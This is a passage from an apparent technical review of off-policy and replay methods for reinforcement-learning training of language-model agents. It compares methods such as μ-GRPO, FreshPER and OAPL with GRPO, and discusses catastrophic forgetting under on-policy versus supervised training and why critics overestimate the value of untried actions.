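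Two further problems arise for agents. First, summing over the whole answer leaves one error for all its tokens, so ReVal, like GRPO, can't identify from one episode which step went wrong. Second, the intermediate values cancel only if nothing random happens between tokens. If a web search returns the right page by luck, the agent becomes more likely to succeed even though its own token probabilities haven't changed, and the squared loss attributes that luck to the tokens. ReVal reports no multi-turn results, so it's unclear how much this matters.

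*SAPO* (2026) reads values from the logits just before and after each of an agent's messages, which gives each turn separate credit. But it trains PPO-style on one new rollout per task, so it does not test replay.

### Is soft actor-critic for language models unexplored?

SAC-GLAM applied soft actor-critic's own losses to language models in 2024, though only with short lists of commands. ArCHer has no entropy bonus, but its actor learns from an off-policy $Q$ on free text. Taken literally, then, a June 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues is wrong to say that existing actor-critic methods for language models use the critic only to reduce variance, as PPO does, and that training in the style of soft actor-critic "remains unexplored". The survey does mention ArCHer, but under hierarchical reinforcement learning, which may be why Yang and colleagues did not count it here. Clavier and colleagues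 also cite an offline soft actor-critic for language models by Ji and colleagues, and expect its importance weights to cause high variance.

The verdict is fairer as a claim about scale. ArCHer's main results come from a 100-million-parameter actor, and Digi-Q never updated its critic on new experience. NLAC used a 32-billion-parameter model, but its critic writes a critique instead of estimating a numerical $Q$. None of these experiments compares a numerical off-policy critic with GRPO on a large agent that reasons at length before it acts.

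The survey gives two reasons for the gap, and neither is convincing. One is that sending gradients back through a large critic takes too much compute. Soft actor-critic does this for robots, whose actions are continuous, to compute how a slightly larger force would change $Q$. The version for discrete actions, ArCHer and Digi-Q all treat $Q$ as a fixed number when they update the actor, so that update sends no gradients through the critic. The critic still has to be trained, but a small text encoder was enough for ArCHer, and a small network on frozen features was enough for Digi-Q.

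The survey's other reason, that discrete soft actor-critic can't cope with vocabularies of up to 150,000 tokens, is weak. Summing 150,000 numbers takes very little compute compared with running the model that produces them, and message-level methods skip the sum. The harder problem, which the survey mentions elsewhere, is estimating values from old data when rewards are sparse and episodes are long. The poor results of token-level Q-learning in ArCHer's experiments support this explanation.

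Language-model researchers have also needed replay less than robotics researchers have. The survey notes that a program can restart a language task at will and sample many answers to the same prompt, which makes the answers' average reward an easy substitute for a critic. This holds for mathematics problems, but much less for live websites or conversations with customers.

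## How far can policy-gradient methods go with old data?

The simplest alternative to an off-policy critic is to keep GRPO, or a similar critic-free method, and adapt it to older data. This avoids a second large network, a critic that starts untrained, and bootstrapping errors. On mathematics and code, several such methods now learn from data hundreds of updates old. There is less evidence on multi-turn tasks, and most of it covers data only a few steps old. These methods all still score an old episode by its final reward, and none relabels goals.

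### Limiting the importance ratios

Some methods keep the importance ratio but limit the damage that extreme values can do. TOPR, by Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), is a variant of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method without clipping. It treats successes, which have a positive reward $R$, differently from failures, which have a negative one. For stored answers $\tau$, its gradient is

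$$\sum_{R(\tau)>0} R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \;+\; \sum_{R(\tau)<0} \min\!\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)},\,1\Big)\, R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau).$$

A success keeps its full weight however old it is, but a failure's weight shrinks as the model becomes less likely to give that answer. A failure that has become a hundred times less likely counts for 1% of its full weight. Failures are treated differently because an answer's probability can't rise above 1, while its log-probability can fall without limit. Without the reduction, training could keep pushing down an answer that the model no longer gives, and disturb other answers that depend on the same parameters.

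M2PO, by Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025), averages the squared logarithm of each token's ratio over the batch and leaves out the most extreme tokens until the average falls below a limit. A few tokens can dominate this average. If a token's probability has dropped from 0.30 to 0.03, its squared log-ratio is 5.3, as much as about 2,100 tokens with the typical drift of 0.05 from the earlier example. Removing a few tokens can therefore make a batch usable, whereas PPO's clip discards many harmless tokens as the data ages. Other methods, including SAO, which also uses a critic, apply a fixed range to each token's ratio. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) describes a similar rule in IcePop, a method for asynchronous training.

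For agents, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2025) proposed turn-level importance sampling, in which all the tokens in a message share one ratio. This suits an environment that responds only to finished messages, but messages can be long. With a drift of 0.05 per token, the full product of ratios over 500 tokens would leave an effective share of 29%. Using the geometric mean of the token ratios instead removes nearly all of that noise, but the mean is not the correct weight. Neither version includes the ratios from earlier turns, so neither corrects for how often the current policy would reach this point in the episode.

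### Why old failures can break training

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* trains on much older data. Its method, μ-GRPO, generates a large set of answers to mathematics problems with the model frozen, then makes 1,024 updates on that set before generating another. Standard GRPO typically makes about four updates per set.

With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, more and more tokens fell outside the range, and accuracy levelled off early. Widening the range to 0–5 restored fast learning, so the old answers still contained useful information. But training collapsed later in the same run.

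The collapse came from failed answers in which at least one token's ratio had dropped below a tiny threshold, such as 0.0001. Masking only those tokens did not help, but masking the tokens that followed them did. The model now rarely reaches the situations in which those later tokens appeared, and single-token ratios do not correct for that. This is direct evidence that omitting this correction can destroy a training run. μ-GRPO's crude fix is to ignore any failed answer that contains such a token.

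With this rule, μ-GRPO matched or beat standard GRPO's average accuracy on four of five models. But it trains on each answer only once, so it needs as many answers as GRPO. It saves time by switching less often between generating and training. An agent trained this way would need as many steps in its environment, so tolerance for old data does not by itself improve sample efficiency.

### Mixing old rollouts with fresh ones

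To reduce interaction with the environment, a method has to reuse rollouts. The usual way is to add stored rollouts to GRPO's fresh batch, as RePO (Siheng Li et al., 2025) does. The fresh rollouts come from the current policy, which limits how far the stored ones can skew the update.

*RLEP* (2025) trains a model until it stops improving, saves its correct answers, and then restarts training from the beginning with a mixture of saved and fresh answers. The second run learns faster, but it depends on having completed the first. *ExGRPO* (2026) reuses answers from within a single run, selecting them by correctness and entropy. Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, it beat on-policy training by an average of 3.5 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.6 points on general ones. It also stabilised some runs in which on-policy training failed.

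Naive replay, which draws the whole batch from a common pool of old and new rollouts, often does worse than no replay. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, trained three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics. Their method keeps every fresh rollout, adds half as many stored ones and deletes any that are more than ten training steps old. It draws rollouts with large advantages more often. At the paper's settings, for example, it draws the one success in a group of eight about 2.6 times as often as each of the seven failures.

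| Model size | GRPO | Naive replay | Yoo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 11.2 ± 0.2 | 11.3 ± 0.2 | 11.8 ± 0.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 15.9 ± 0.1 | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 16.5 ± 0.2 |
| 4 billion | 27.8 ± 1.0 | 26.9 ± 1.7 | 29.4 ± 2.3 |

The scores are averages over five benchmarks, with the standard deviation between seeds. The gain at 4 billion parameters is the largest but the least certain, because it is smaller than the spread between seeds. The method limits how old the data can get but, as Yoo and colleagues point out, does not remove the bias of old data.

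### Selecting data by drift instead of age

Age is a rough guide to how much a policy has changed. Park and Chang (2026), in *Headroom-Drift Replay*, measure the change directly. They store whole groups of GRPO attempts, together with the probabilities that the original policy gave each token. Before reusing a group, the current model reads it again, and the program computes the average squared log-ratio over its $n$ tokens:

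$$\text{Drift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\log\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i) - \log\mu(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^2.$$

M2PO limits this same quantity, but here it determines whether a whole group may enter the batch. Squaring prevents rises and falls in probability from cancelling out. Processing a stored group takes one parallel pass through the model and no interaction with the environment.

The program tries groups in order of headroom, a measure of how much is left to learn. A token in a successful answer has a headroom of 1 minus its probability, and a token in a failed answer has a headroom equal to its probability. Language models usually give their chosen tokens high probabilities. If every token had a probability of 0.9 and all answers were equally long, a group with one success and seven failures would score 0.8, and a group with six successes and two failures would score 0.3. The ranking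 therefore favours hard problems that the model has solved once or twice, much like Yoo's priorities. It also selects many old failed answers, so the drift limit is important.

In the experiments, the selected groups were one to seven steps old, and 44% were at least three steps old, whereas naive replay used only groups from the previous step. Age was an unreliable guide to drift, since even some of the youngest groups exceeded the drift limit. The limit also needs tuning. On a search task, three settings a factor of ten apart accepted 6%, 40% and 94% of groups, and only the middle one was both selective and stable.

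That search task, in which the agent answers questions by querying a search engine over several turns, is one of the few multi-turn tests of replay with GRPO. Averaged over seven sets of questions, Park and Chang's method scored 35.8%, compared with 32.1% for GRPO with 1.5 times as many fresh rollouts. But naive replay scored 35.5%, so careful selection added almost nothing to the average. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method beat naive replay by more, 39.6% to 37.4%, though that test used only four attempts per question. On search, the benefit seems to come mostly from replaying very recent data, rather than from selecting it carefully.

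### FreshPER: letting priorities fade

Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, offer the broadest test on multi-turn tasks. Their method, FreshPER, is a version of **prioritised replay**, a technique from game-playing agents that samples the most informative records most often. They argue that ordinary prioritised replay fails for language models because a record keeps its high priority long after the policy has moved on. FreshPER lets the priority fade:

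$$p_i = \big(|r_i| + \epsilon\big)\, e^{-\Delta_i/\tau},$$

where $r_i$ is the episode's reward, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, $\Delta_i$ is the record's age in gradient updates and $\tau$ sets the speed of the decay. The exponential shape follows from the effective sample size, which is at most $n e^{-D}$ for $n$ records if $D$ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the old one. If $D$ grows steadily with each update, a record's usefulness falls exponentially with its age.

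The training algorithm is REINFORCE++, which has no critic. After each update on fresh data, FreshPER makes two more on stored episodes. The table shows the best score each method reached during training.

| Task | Model size | Fresh data only | Replay without decay | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a search engine | 7 billion | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| Competition mathematics, three tries | 7 billion | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
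| Sokoban, simple | 0.5 billion | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban, hard | 0.5 billion | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| FrozenLake, text | 0.5 billion | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake, images | 3 billion | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry with diagrams | 3 billion | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle scored from −1 to 3, and in FrozenLake the agent crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole. FreshPER did best on every task, and replay without decay always did worse than training on fresh data. When a failed episode earns 0, as in the search task, both replay methods almost never replay failures. Replay without decay did worse than fresh data even there, so choosing old successes is not enough to make replay safe.

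FreshPER makes three times as many updates per fresh batch as the on-policy baseline, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reusing old data from the effect of more training. All the runs used the same random seed, and comparing them by their best scores favors runs with lucky fluctuations. On the text version of FrozenLake, the difference is about one episode in a validation batch of 128.

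The decay also has a surprisingly large effect. The program samples an episode that is 500 updates old about 55% as often as a new one with the same reward at $\tau = 500$, and about 82% as often at $\tau = 1{,}500$. Yet on simple Sokoban, $\tau = 500$ reached 2.30, while $\tau = 1{,}500$ failed completely, at −0.90. On the text version of FrozenLake, however, $\tau = 1{,}000$ did best, with 1,500 close behind. More seeds would show how much of this sensitivity is real.

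Replay also did not help on an easy navigation game or on school mathematics that the model had nearly mastered. *ReFlow* (2026) states that replay alone does not guarantee better training.

### OAPL: a regression without ratios

All the methods above start from the policy gradient, which calls for fresh data, and then repair it. OAPL, the method of Ritter and colleagues, starts instead from the same kind of KL-penalised problem as ReVal. But it measures distance from $\mu$, the policy in the rollout engine, which may lag far behind the trainer. For a prompt $x$, the problem is

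$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

The average of the second term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. To solve the problem, define

$$V^*(x) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big], \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \mu(y \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-V^*(x))/\beta}.$$

$V^*$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. Rearranging the second definition gives $r = V^* + \beta\log(\pi^*/\mu)$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

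$$V^*(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. OAPL therefore trains the model to satisfy the rearranged equation, as ReVal does with its reference model. It samples $G$ answers from $\mu$, estimates $V^*$ from their rewards, and minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\mu(y_i \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y_i) - \hat V^*(x)\big)\Big)^2, \qquad \hat V^*(x) = \beta\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}.$$

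If the estimate of $V^*$ is right, $\pi^*$ minimises this loss whichever policy wrote the answers.

The gradient shows how the loss behaves in practice. Each step changes the log-probability of answer $y_i$ in proportion to

$$r(x,y_i) - \hat V^*(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\mu(y_i \mid x)}.$$

Just after the trainer and the rollout engine synchronise, the last term is zero, so the update is an ordinary policy gradient. As the model moves away from $\mu$, the last term shrinks the gradient and eventually reverses it, whereas PPO's clip only sets it to zero.

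Ritter and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 in the estimate of $V^*$ and to 0.001 in the loss. In a group with two successes out of eight, $\hat V^*$ is $\log\big((6+2e)/8\big) = 0.36$, so a success starts with a push of 0.64 and a failure with −0.36. If the model raises the log-probability of the tokens in a successful 10,000-token answer by an average of 0.01, the log-probability of the whole answer rises by 100, but the push falls only from 0.64 to 0.54.

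With two different values, however, the derivation no longer holds exactly. The loss would be zero only if each successful answer became $e^{640}$ times as likely, which is impossible when a quarter of all answers already succeed. The derivation motivates OAPL but does not guarantee that it finds the best policy from old data, so the case for the method depends mainly on its results.

### OAPL against GRPO and DeepCoder

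Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics three times with OAPL and three times with GRPO. OAPL gave the rollout engine new weights every 50 updates, while GRPO learned from data at most one update old and corrected its ratios for the difference between the rollout engine and the trainer. OAPL still had higher accuracy on all three competition benchmarks, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts to find a right answer. It also learned stably when it synchronised the weights only every 100 updates.

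GRPO's entropy collapsed during training and OAPL's did not, which may explain why OAPL stayed ahead of GRPO when given many attempts. Part of the lead may come from tuning, since the researchers searched over OAPL's two values of $\beta$.

The code experiment used much older data. Ritter and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model, generated eight answers per problem, discarded the problems where none was correct, and trained on the rest for one pass. They then used the improved model to generate new answers to 4,000 problems and trained on those for four passes. The rollout engine's weights changed only between the two rounds, which created a lag of about 400 updates.

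They compared the OAPL model with DeepCoder, a public model that other researchers had trained from the same starting point with a modified GRPO. On 279 programming problems, the OAPL model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, whether each model had one attempt or many. Its training used about 200,000 generated answers, while DeepCoder's used about 650,000. Counting each of DeepCoder's shorter early answers as half an answer lowers its total to about 580,000, still nearly three times OAPL's.

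This is the strongest evidence that a method without a critic can learn well from old data, but it is not a controlled test of the algorithm. Ritter and colleagues filtered out hopeless problems before training and reported the best of four saved versions of their model. They also could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6% and compared their model with the lower score they measured.

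OAPL also limits replay, since it empties its buffer at every synchronisation, when the rollout engine receives new weights. An answer can contribute to hundreds of updates before then. OAPL empties the buffer because the estimate of $V^*$ and the target for each answer are specific to one policy $\mu$. A buffer with answers from many policies would pull the model towards a different optimum for each policy.

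*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) uses a shared buffer that several rollout engines fill while the trainer runs. Its squared loss also works on data from other policies, but the choice of what to replay still matters. Sampling only high-reward answers can make the model's answers less varied, so the method alternates between recent answers and answers chosen by reward.

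### How much replay is worth its cost?

Arnal and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, a study published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, ask how much replay gives the best result for a fixed amount of compute. Fresh rollouts give better updates, but generating them can take most of the compute. The technical summary *RL Experience Replay* (2026) sets out their model. In slightly different notation, the noise that remains for a given budget is proportional to

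$$\sigma^2(h)\,\Big(1+\frac{u}{g}\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{u}+\frac{1}{h}+\rho\Big).$$

Here $g$ is the compute needed to generate a rollout relative to the compute needed to train on it, and $u$ is the average number of times the trainer uses each rollout. The buffer holds $h$ rounds of rollouts, so a larger $h$ means older data. The term $\sigma^2(h)$ is the noise from staleness, which grows with $h$, while $1/h$ falls as a larger buffer makes the samples more diverse. The constant $\rho$ accounts for the relation between samples in the buffer, since each one affects the model that generates the next.

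For a given buffer size, the best amount of reuse is

$$u^* = \sqrt{\frac{g}{\rho + 1/h}}.$$

Suppose that generating a rollout takes three times as much compute as training on it, the buffer holds ten rounds and $\rho = 0.1$. Each rollout should then be used about 3.9 times. If the compute for generation quadruples, the best number doubles to about 7.7. The formula therefore favors more reuse for agents, whose rollouts are slow and take a lot of compute. But it assumes a very small learning rate, at which only noise matters. It leaves out the bias from stale data, which made several of the methods above fail.

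The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Inference workers filled a first-in, first-out buffer, and trainers sampled from it without removing anything. One good configuration used five inference workers and three trainers instead of six and two. This lowered the ratio of inference workers to trainers from 3 to 1.67, which cut generation per update by 44% and total compute per update by a third. The model may learn slightly less from each update with replay, but according to the summary, the overall saving was up to 40% of inference compute without a loss of accuracy.

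Arnal and colleagues also found that replay preserves entropy. According to *RL Experience Replay*, replay improved **pass@k**, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, even more than it improved single attempts. This is probably because a buffer contains answers from earlier, more varied versions of the policy. OAPL also maintained entropy, and Park and Chang found that replay delayed entropy collapse on mathematics. For an agent that must find a rare reward by chance, this variety could be as valuable as the saved compute, but these experiments do not test that.

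Two refinements are consistent with the evidence from TOPR and μ-GRPO that training on old failures is riskier than training on old successes. One reserves part of the buffer for correct answers. The other replaces GRPO's loss with AsymRE, which uses no importance ratios and learned more stably when the trainer reused rollouts heavily.

### How old is too old?

The methods disagree widely about the age at which data stops being useful:

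| Method | Age of the data | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | Limit of 10 steps worked best | Mathematics |
| Park and Chang | 1 to 7 steps | Mathematics, images, search |
| OAPL | 50 to 100 updates; about 400 | Mathematics; code |
| μ-GRPO | Up to 1,024 updates | Mathematics |
| FreshPER | Fades over 500 to 1,000 updates | Mathematics, images, games, search |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the loss. GRPO's loss, with a small change to its clipping, works best with data a few steps old. Losses that filter out dangerous failures or don't use ratios tolerate data a hundred times older.

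How well a method tolerates old data also depends on the learning rate. In *Staleness-Learning Rate Scaling Laws for Asynchronous RLHF*, Song and colleagues (2026) derive two upper limits on a stable learning rate, one that falls in proportion to the lag and one that depends on the training horizon. When the second limit is lower, changing the lag appears to make little difference. A method can then look robust to old data in an experiment even though a higher learning rate would show that it is sensitive to lag.

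Most results on very old data come from tasks where the model gives a single answer to a mathematics or programming problem. The experiments with OAPL and μ-GRPO, and the replay study by Arnal and colleagues, include no multi-turn agents. The earlier replay methods don't transfer easily to agents either. Park and Chang left ExGRPO out of their search experiments because its code is written for one prompt and one answer, and adapting it to tool calls would have taken substantial re-engineering.

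Developers seem to be more careful about old data when training agents. Huang and colleagues tested their asynchronous training method with an allowed lag of ten updates on mathematics but only two on multi-turn tool use, though they chose these settings rather than measuring a limit. The training system in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) is stricter. It excludes tokens generated by outdated weights from the loss, and it drops an agent's whole episode when too small a share of the tokens is fresh. The main evidence that agents can learn from much older episodes comes from FreshPER, in single runs with models of at most 7 billion parameters.

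### Credit for single steps, and new goals

In the old episode described earlier, the agent fed the mouse and then wandered off. FreshPER gives this episode a priority close to zero and almost never replays it. OAPL replays it but computes a single error for the whole episode, so it lowers the probability of the feeding along with the wandering. μ-GRPO does the same, unless the current model gives part of the episode such a low probability that the method drops it. An off-policy critic could credit the feeding, but none of these three methods does.

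This gap is common in the field. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all reinforcement learning for language models assigns credit from complete returns. A turn-level importance ratio does not help, because it changes how strongly a message counts but not whether the method treats it as good or bad. Ritter and colleagues name off-policy value functions as a next step for their own approach, to assign credit better. OAPL also shares ReVal's weakness in unpredictable environments, where the loss credits the agent's own tokens for lucky responses from the environment.

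Relabelling is even harder for methods that use ratios, because a new goal makes the ratios extreme. A drift limit like Park and Chang's would probably reject most relabelled episodes for the same reason.

OAPL comes closer, since its loss accepts answers from any source. To relabel an episode, the program could put the new goal in the prompt, recompute the probabilities under both $\mu$ and the current policy, and score the episode again. But it would also need $V^*$ for the new goal, which OAPL estimates from a group of answers sampled from $\mu$ for the same prompt. The buffer contains no such group, because $\mu$ was never prompted with the new goal. Either the agent would have to attempt that goal several times, which uses up the interaction that relabelling was meant to save, or a learned value function would have to supply the estimate.

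## What does training on fresh data protect against?

Old data can still do harm even when a method is able to learn from it. Researchers who favour on-policy training argue that it preserves the abilities a model already has, lets an agent find out quickly when it is wrong about an action, and avoids training a network repeatedly on its earliest experience. The first benefit has the strongest evidence in language models, but most of that evidence compares on-policy training with supervised training on another model's answers, not with replay. Evidence for the other two comes mainly from games and simulated robots.

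### Forgetting under supervised and on-policy training

**Catastrophic forgetting** is the loss of old abilities when a network learns something new. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded answers, is known for causing it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool calls, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and coding, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

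Under any method, a model forgets more when it is trained harder on a new skill, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new skill and retaining old ones. As the new skill improved, scores on the old tasks stayed nearly flat with GRPO but fell with supervised training, most sharply for the models learning mathematics.

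*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The answers for supervised training came from a 70-billion-parameter model. Supervised training on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, raised Llama 8B's score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks.

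Both groups then looked for the cause. Chen's group removed GRPO's KL penalty, which made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Shenfeld's group trained models only on correct answers sampled from the current model, and they retained old skills about as well as models trained with GRPO. Training offline on both correct and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. Both groups concluded that the protection comes from sampling from the current model. Chen and colleagues therefore consider an agent's own fresh data safer to learn from than web text or other agents' experience.

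Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that a task often has many right answers. In one small test, a network was shown a picture of a digit and could answer with any digit of the same parity. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network answers "4" with probability 0.7, "2" with probability 0.1 and an odd digit with probability 0.2. Policy-gradient training reweights answers the network already gives. Removing the odd digits raises "4" to 0.875 and "2" to 0.125, a KL divergence from the original of $\ln(1/0.8) = 0.22$. Supervised training could instead teach the network to always answer "2", which is equally correct but takes a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the policy gradient converges to the correct policy with the smallest divergence from the original.

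The protection has limits even in theory. Chen's group simulated old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves. Reinforcement learning moved the new task's curve and left the old knowledge's curve in place, while supervised training took probability away from the old knowledge. But when the model started with a single curve, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised training. It also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

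### The source of the data or the distance moved?

Shenfeld's group found that the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the *new* task's prompts predicted forgetting across training methods. It explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in the digit test and 71% in the language models. They also worked out which correct labels were closest to the original network's answers and trained a network on those labels with ordinary supervised learning. That network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, although none of its labels were on-policy. Training on fresh data therefore seems to be only one way to keep a model close to the original.

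A smaller learning rate is another way to limit forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran Chen's comparison in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, changing only the learning rate and batch size of the supervised runs. Each cell shows the percentage-point change on the new task, then the average change on other tasks.

| Llama model and new task | Supervised, original settings | Supervised, gentler settings | GRPO |
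|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| 8 billion, following instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| 1 billion, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| 1 billion, following instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Gentler settings removed most of the forgetting in every case, though GRPO still caused less forgetting in the smaller model. There is some doubt about the original settings because, for the 8-billion-parameter model, Joshi's group used the learning rate in Chen's released script, which is ten times the rate given in Chen's paper.

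On-policy training also did better on a harder task, questions from the American bar exam. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised training with self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a copy of the model that is given the reference answer corrects them token by token. When they allowed a loss of at most 3 points on old tasks, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on the exam, compared with 7.3 for supervised training.

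How far a model drifts does not fully explain how much it forgets either. Chen's group found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) damaged a small model with harsh supervised training, which cut its scores on two unrelated benchmarks to 83% of their original level. Nie then used the damaged model to teach a second model on text the second model had written itself. The second model drifted almost the same distance but kept 95% of its original scores, though the measure of drift only compared word patterns. In one 3-billion-parameter model, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, also found better retention after reinforcement learning despite a larger KL divergence.

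Part of the answer may be that these studies measure distance in different places. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that uses prompts from the *old* task:

$$|\eta_{\text{before}} - \eta_{\text{after}}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the average reward on the old task, $B$ is the range of rewards and $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens. $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence per token between the models before and after training, measured on text the earlier model writes. With rewards from 0 to 1 and 1,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token limits the drop in average reward to 0.22. At 0.002 the bound reaches 1, which is the full range of rewards, so it no longer rules out any drop. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from a similar bound for each update.

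Luo's group then trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five tasks in a row. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3%, measured just after each task, to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With supervised training, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. On-policy training thus about halved the forgetting. A KL penalty on the current task's prompts did not reliably help. With a penalty on changing the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks, accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%.

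### The model's own older rollouts

A replay buffer usually holds the agent's own earlier behaviour. This should be closer to the current policy than another model's answers, but Chen's group found that training on a model's own earlier answers can also cause forgetting. They had Llama 1B answer MMLU questions once, before training, then trained it on the ones it got right. It lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when learning from the 70-billion-parameter model. When models instead generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, they forgot little or nothing.

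The first result is odd. The original model's correct answers are a sample from the closest policy to it that always answers correctly, so a model that learned this distribution faithfully would have stayed close to the original. But the trained model's KL divergence from the original was about ten times that of GRPO. The likely cause is a high learning rate combined with at most five answers per question, which would fit Joshi's results. If so, the age of the data matters less than how aggressively the program trains on it.

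Replay can even reduce forgetting. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that a model trained on-policy can lose a skill and have no way to recover it. If updates on other problems make a correct solution rare, whole groups of attempts fail, and GRPO gets no learning signal from them.

One study compared the model's current success rate on each test problem with the best rate it had reached so far. By this measure, Qwen3-8B gained 28.2 points on mathematics with GRPO but had lost 17.5 of them by the end of training. With replay of the model's earlier successes added, it gained 22.1 points and lost 4.5, so its final accuracy was 41.3% instead of 34.4%. Replay reduced the loss in seven of eight settings. The exception was an arithmetic puzzle on which the model stopped improving early under GRPO and so had little to forget. Replay still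 raised final accuracy on that puzzle from 31.8% to 58.6%.

A control experiment suggests that the order of on-policy data contributes to forgetting. Successful answers from GRPO runs were used for supervised training, once in their original order and once shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six settings.

These results support only a cautious kind of replay, which uses a supervised term with a weight of 0.1 to make stored successes more likely and never replays failures. The tests covered mathematics, code and logic puzzles, and measured forgetting on problems like those in training, not on unrelated abilities. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports a much smaller experiment, in which replaying self-generated text fully preserved earlier skills in a 2-million-parameter model that learned four simple tasks in sequence.

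Training with an off-policy critic only partly resembles on-policy training. In SAC-GLAM and ArCHer, the actor still reweights its own *current* behaviour, but in stored situations and according to the critic's estimates. If those estimates are wrong, they can push the actor in the same wrong direction for many updates. Shenfeld and colleagues say they did not study online off-policy algorithms, and no published work seems to measure how much an LLM agent forgets when trained with one.

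### Why a critic overrates actions nobody has tried

Suppose a situation offers four commands, each truly worth 0.5. The critic's estimate for each is wrong by 0.1, upwards or downwards with equal probability, so its errors average zero. But the *highest* of the four estimates is 0.6 unless all four errors happen to be downwards, which has a chance of 1 in 16. The average highest estimate is therefore

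$$\tfrac{15}{16}\times 0.6 + \tfrac{1}{16}\times 0.4 = 0.5875.$$

Q-learning uses this maximum in its target, so it overestimates the value of every command that leads to this situation by about 0.09. If the previous situation also offers four equally good commands with independent errors, the overestimate doubles to 0.175. Over five such situations in a row, it reaches 0.44, ignoring the discount. Soft actor-critic averages the estimates over the policy instead of taking the maximum, but its actor shifts towards the commands with the highest estimates, so the average moves towards the maximum.

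An agent that keeps acting can discover such a mistake. If it overrates walking to the lion, it soon walks there and gets no reward, and the critic can learn from the new record. An agent that learns only from stored data never gets that record. *VLM Q-Learning* (2025), which trains vision-language agents, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both identify this missing feedback as the problem. The errors also tend to be largest for actions absent from the data, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the maximum can select those actions.

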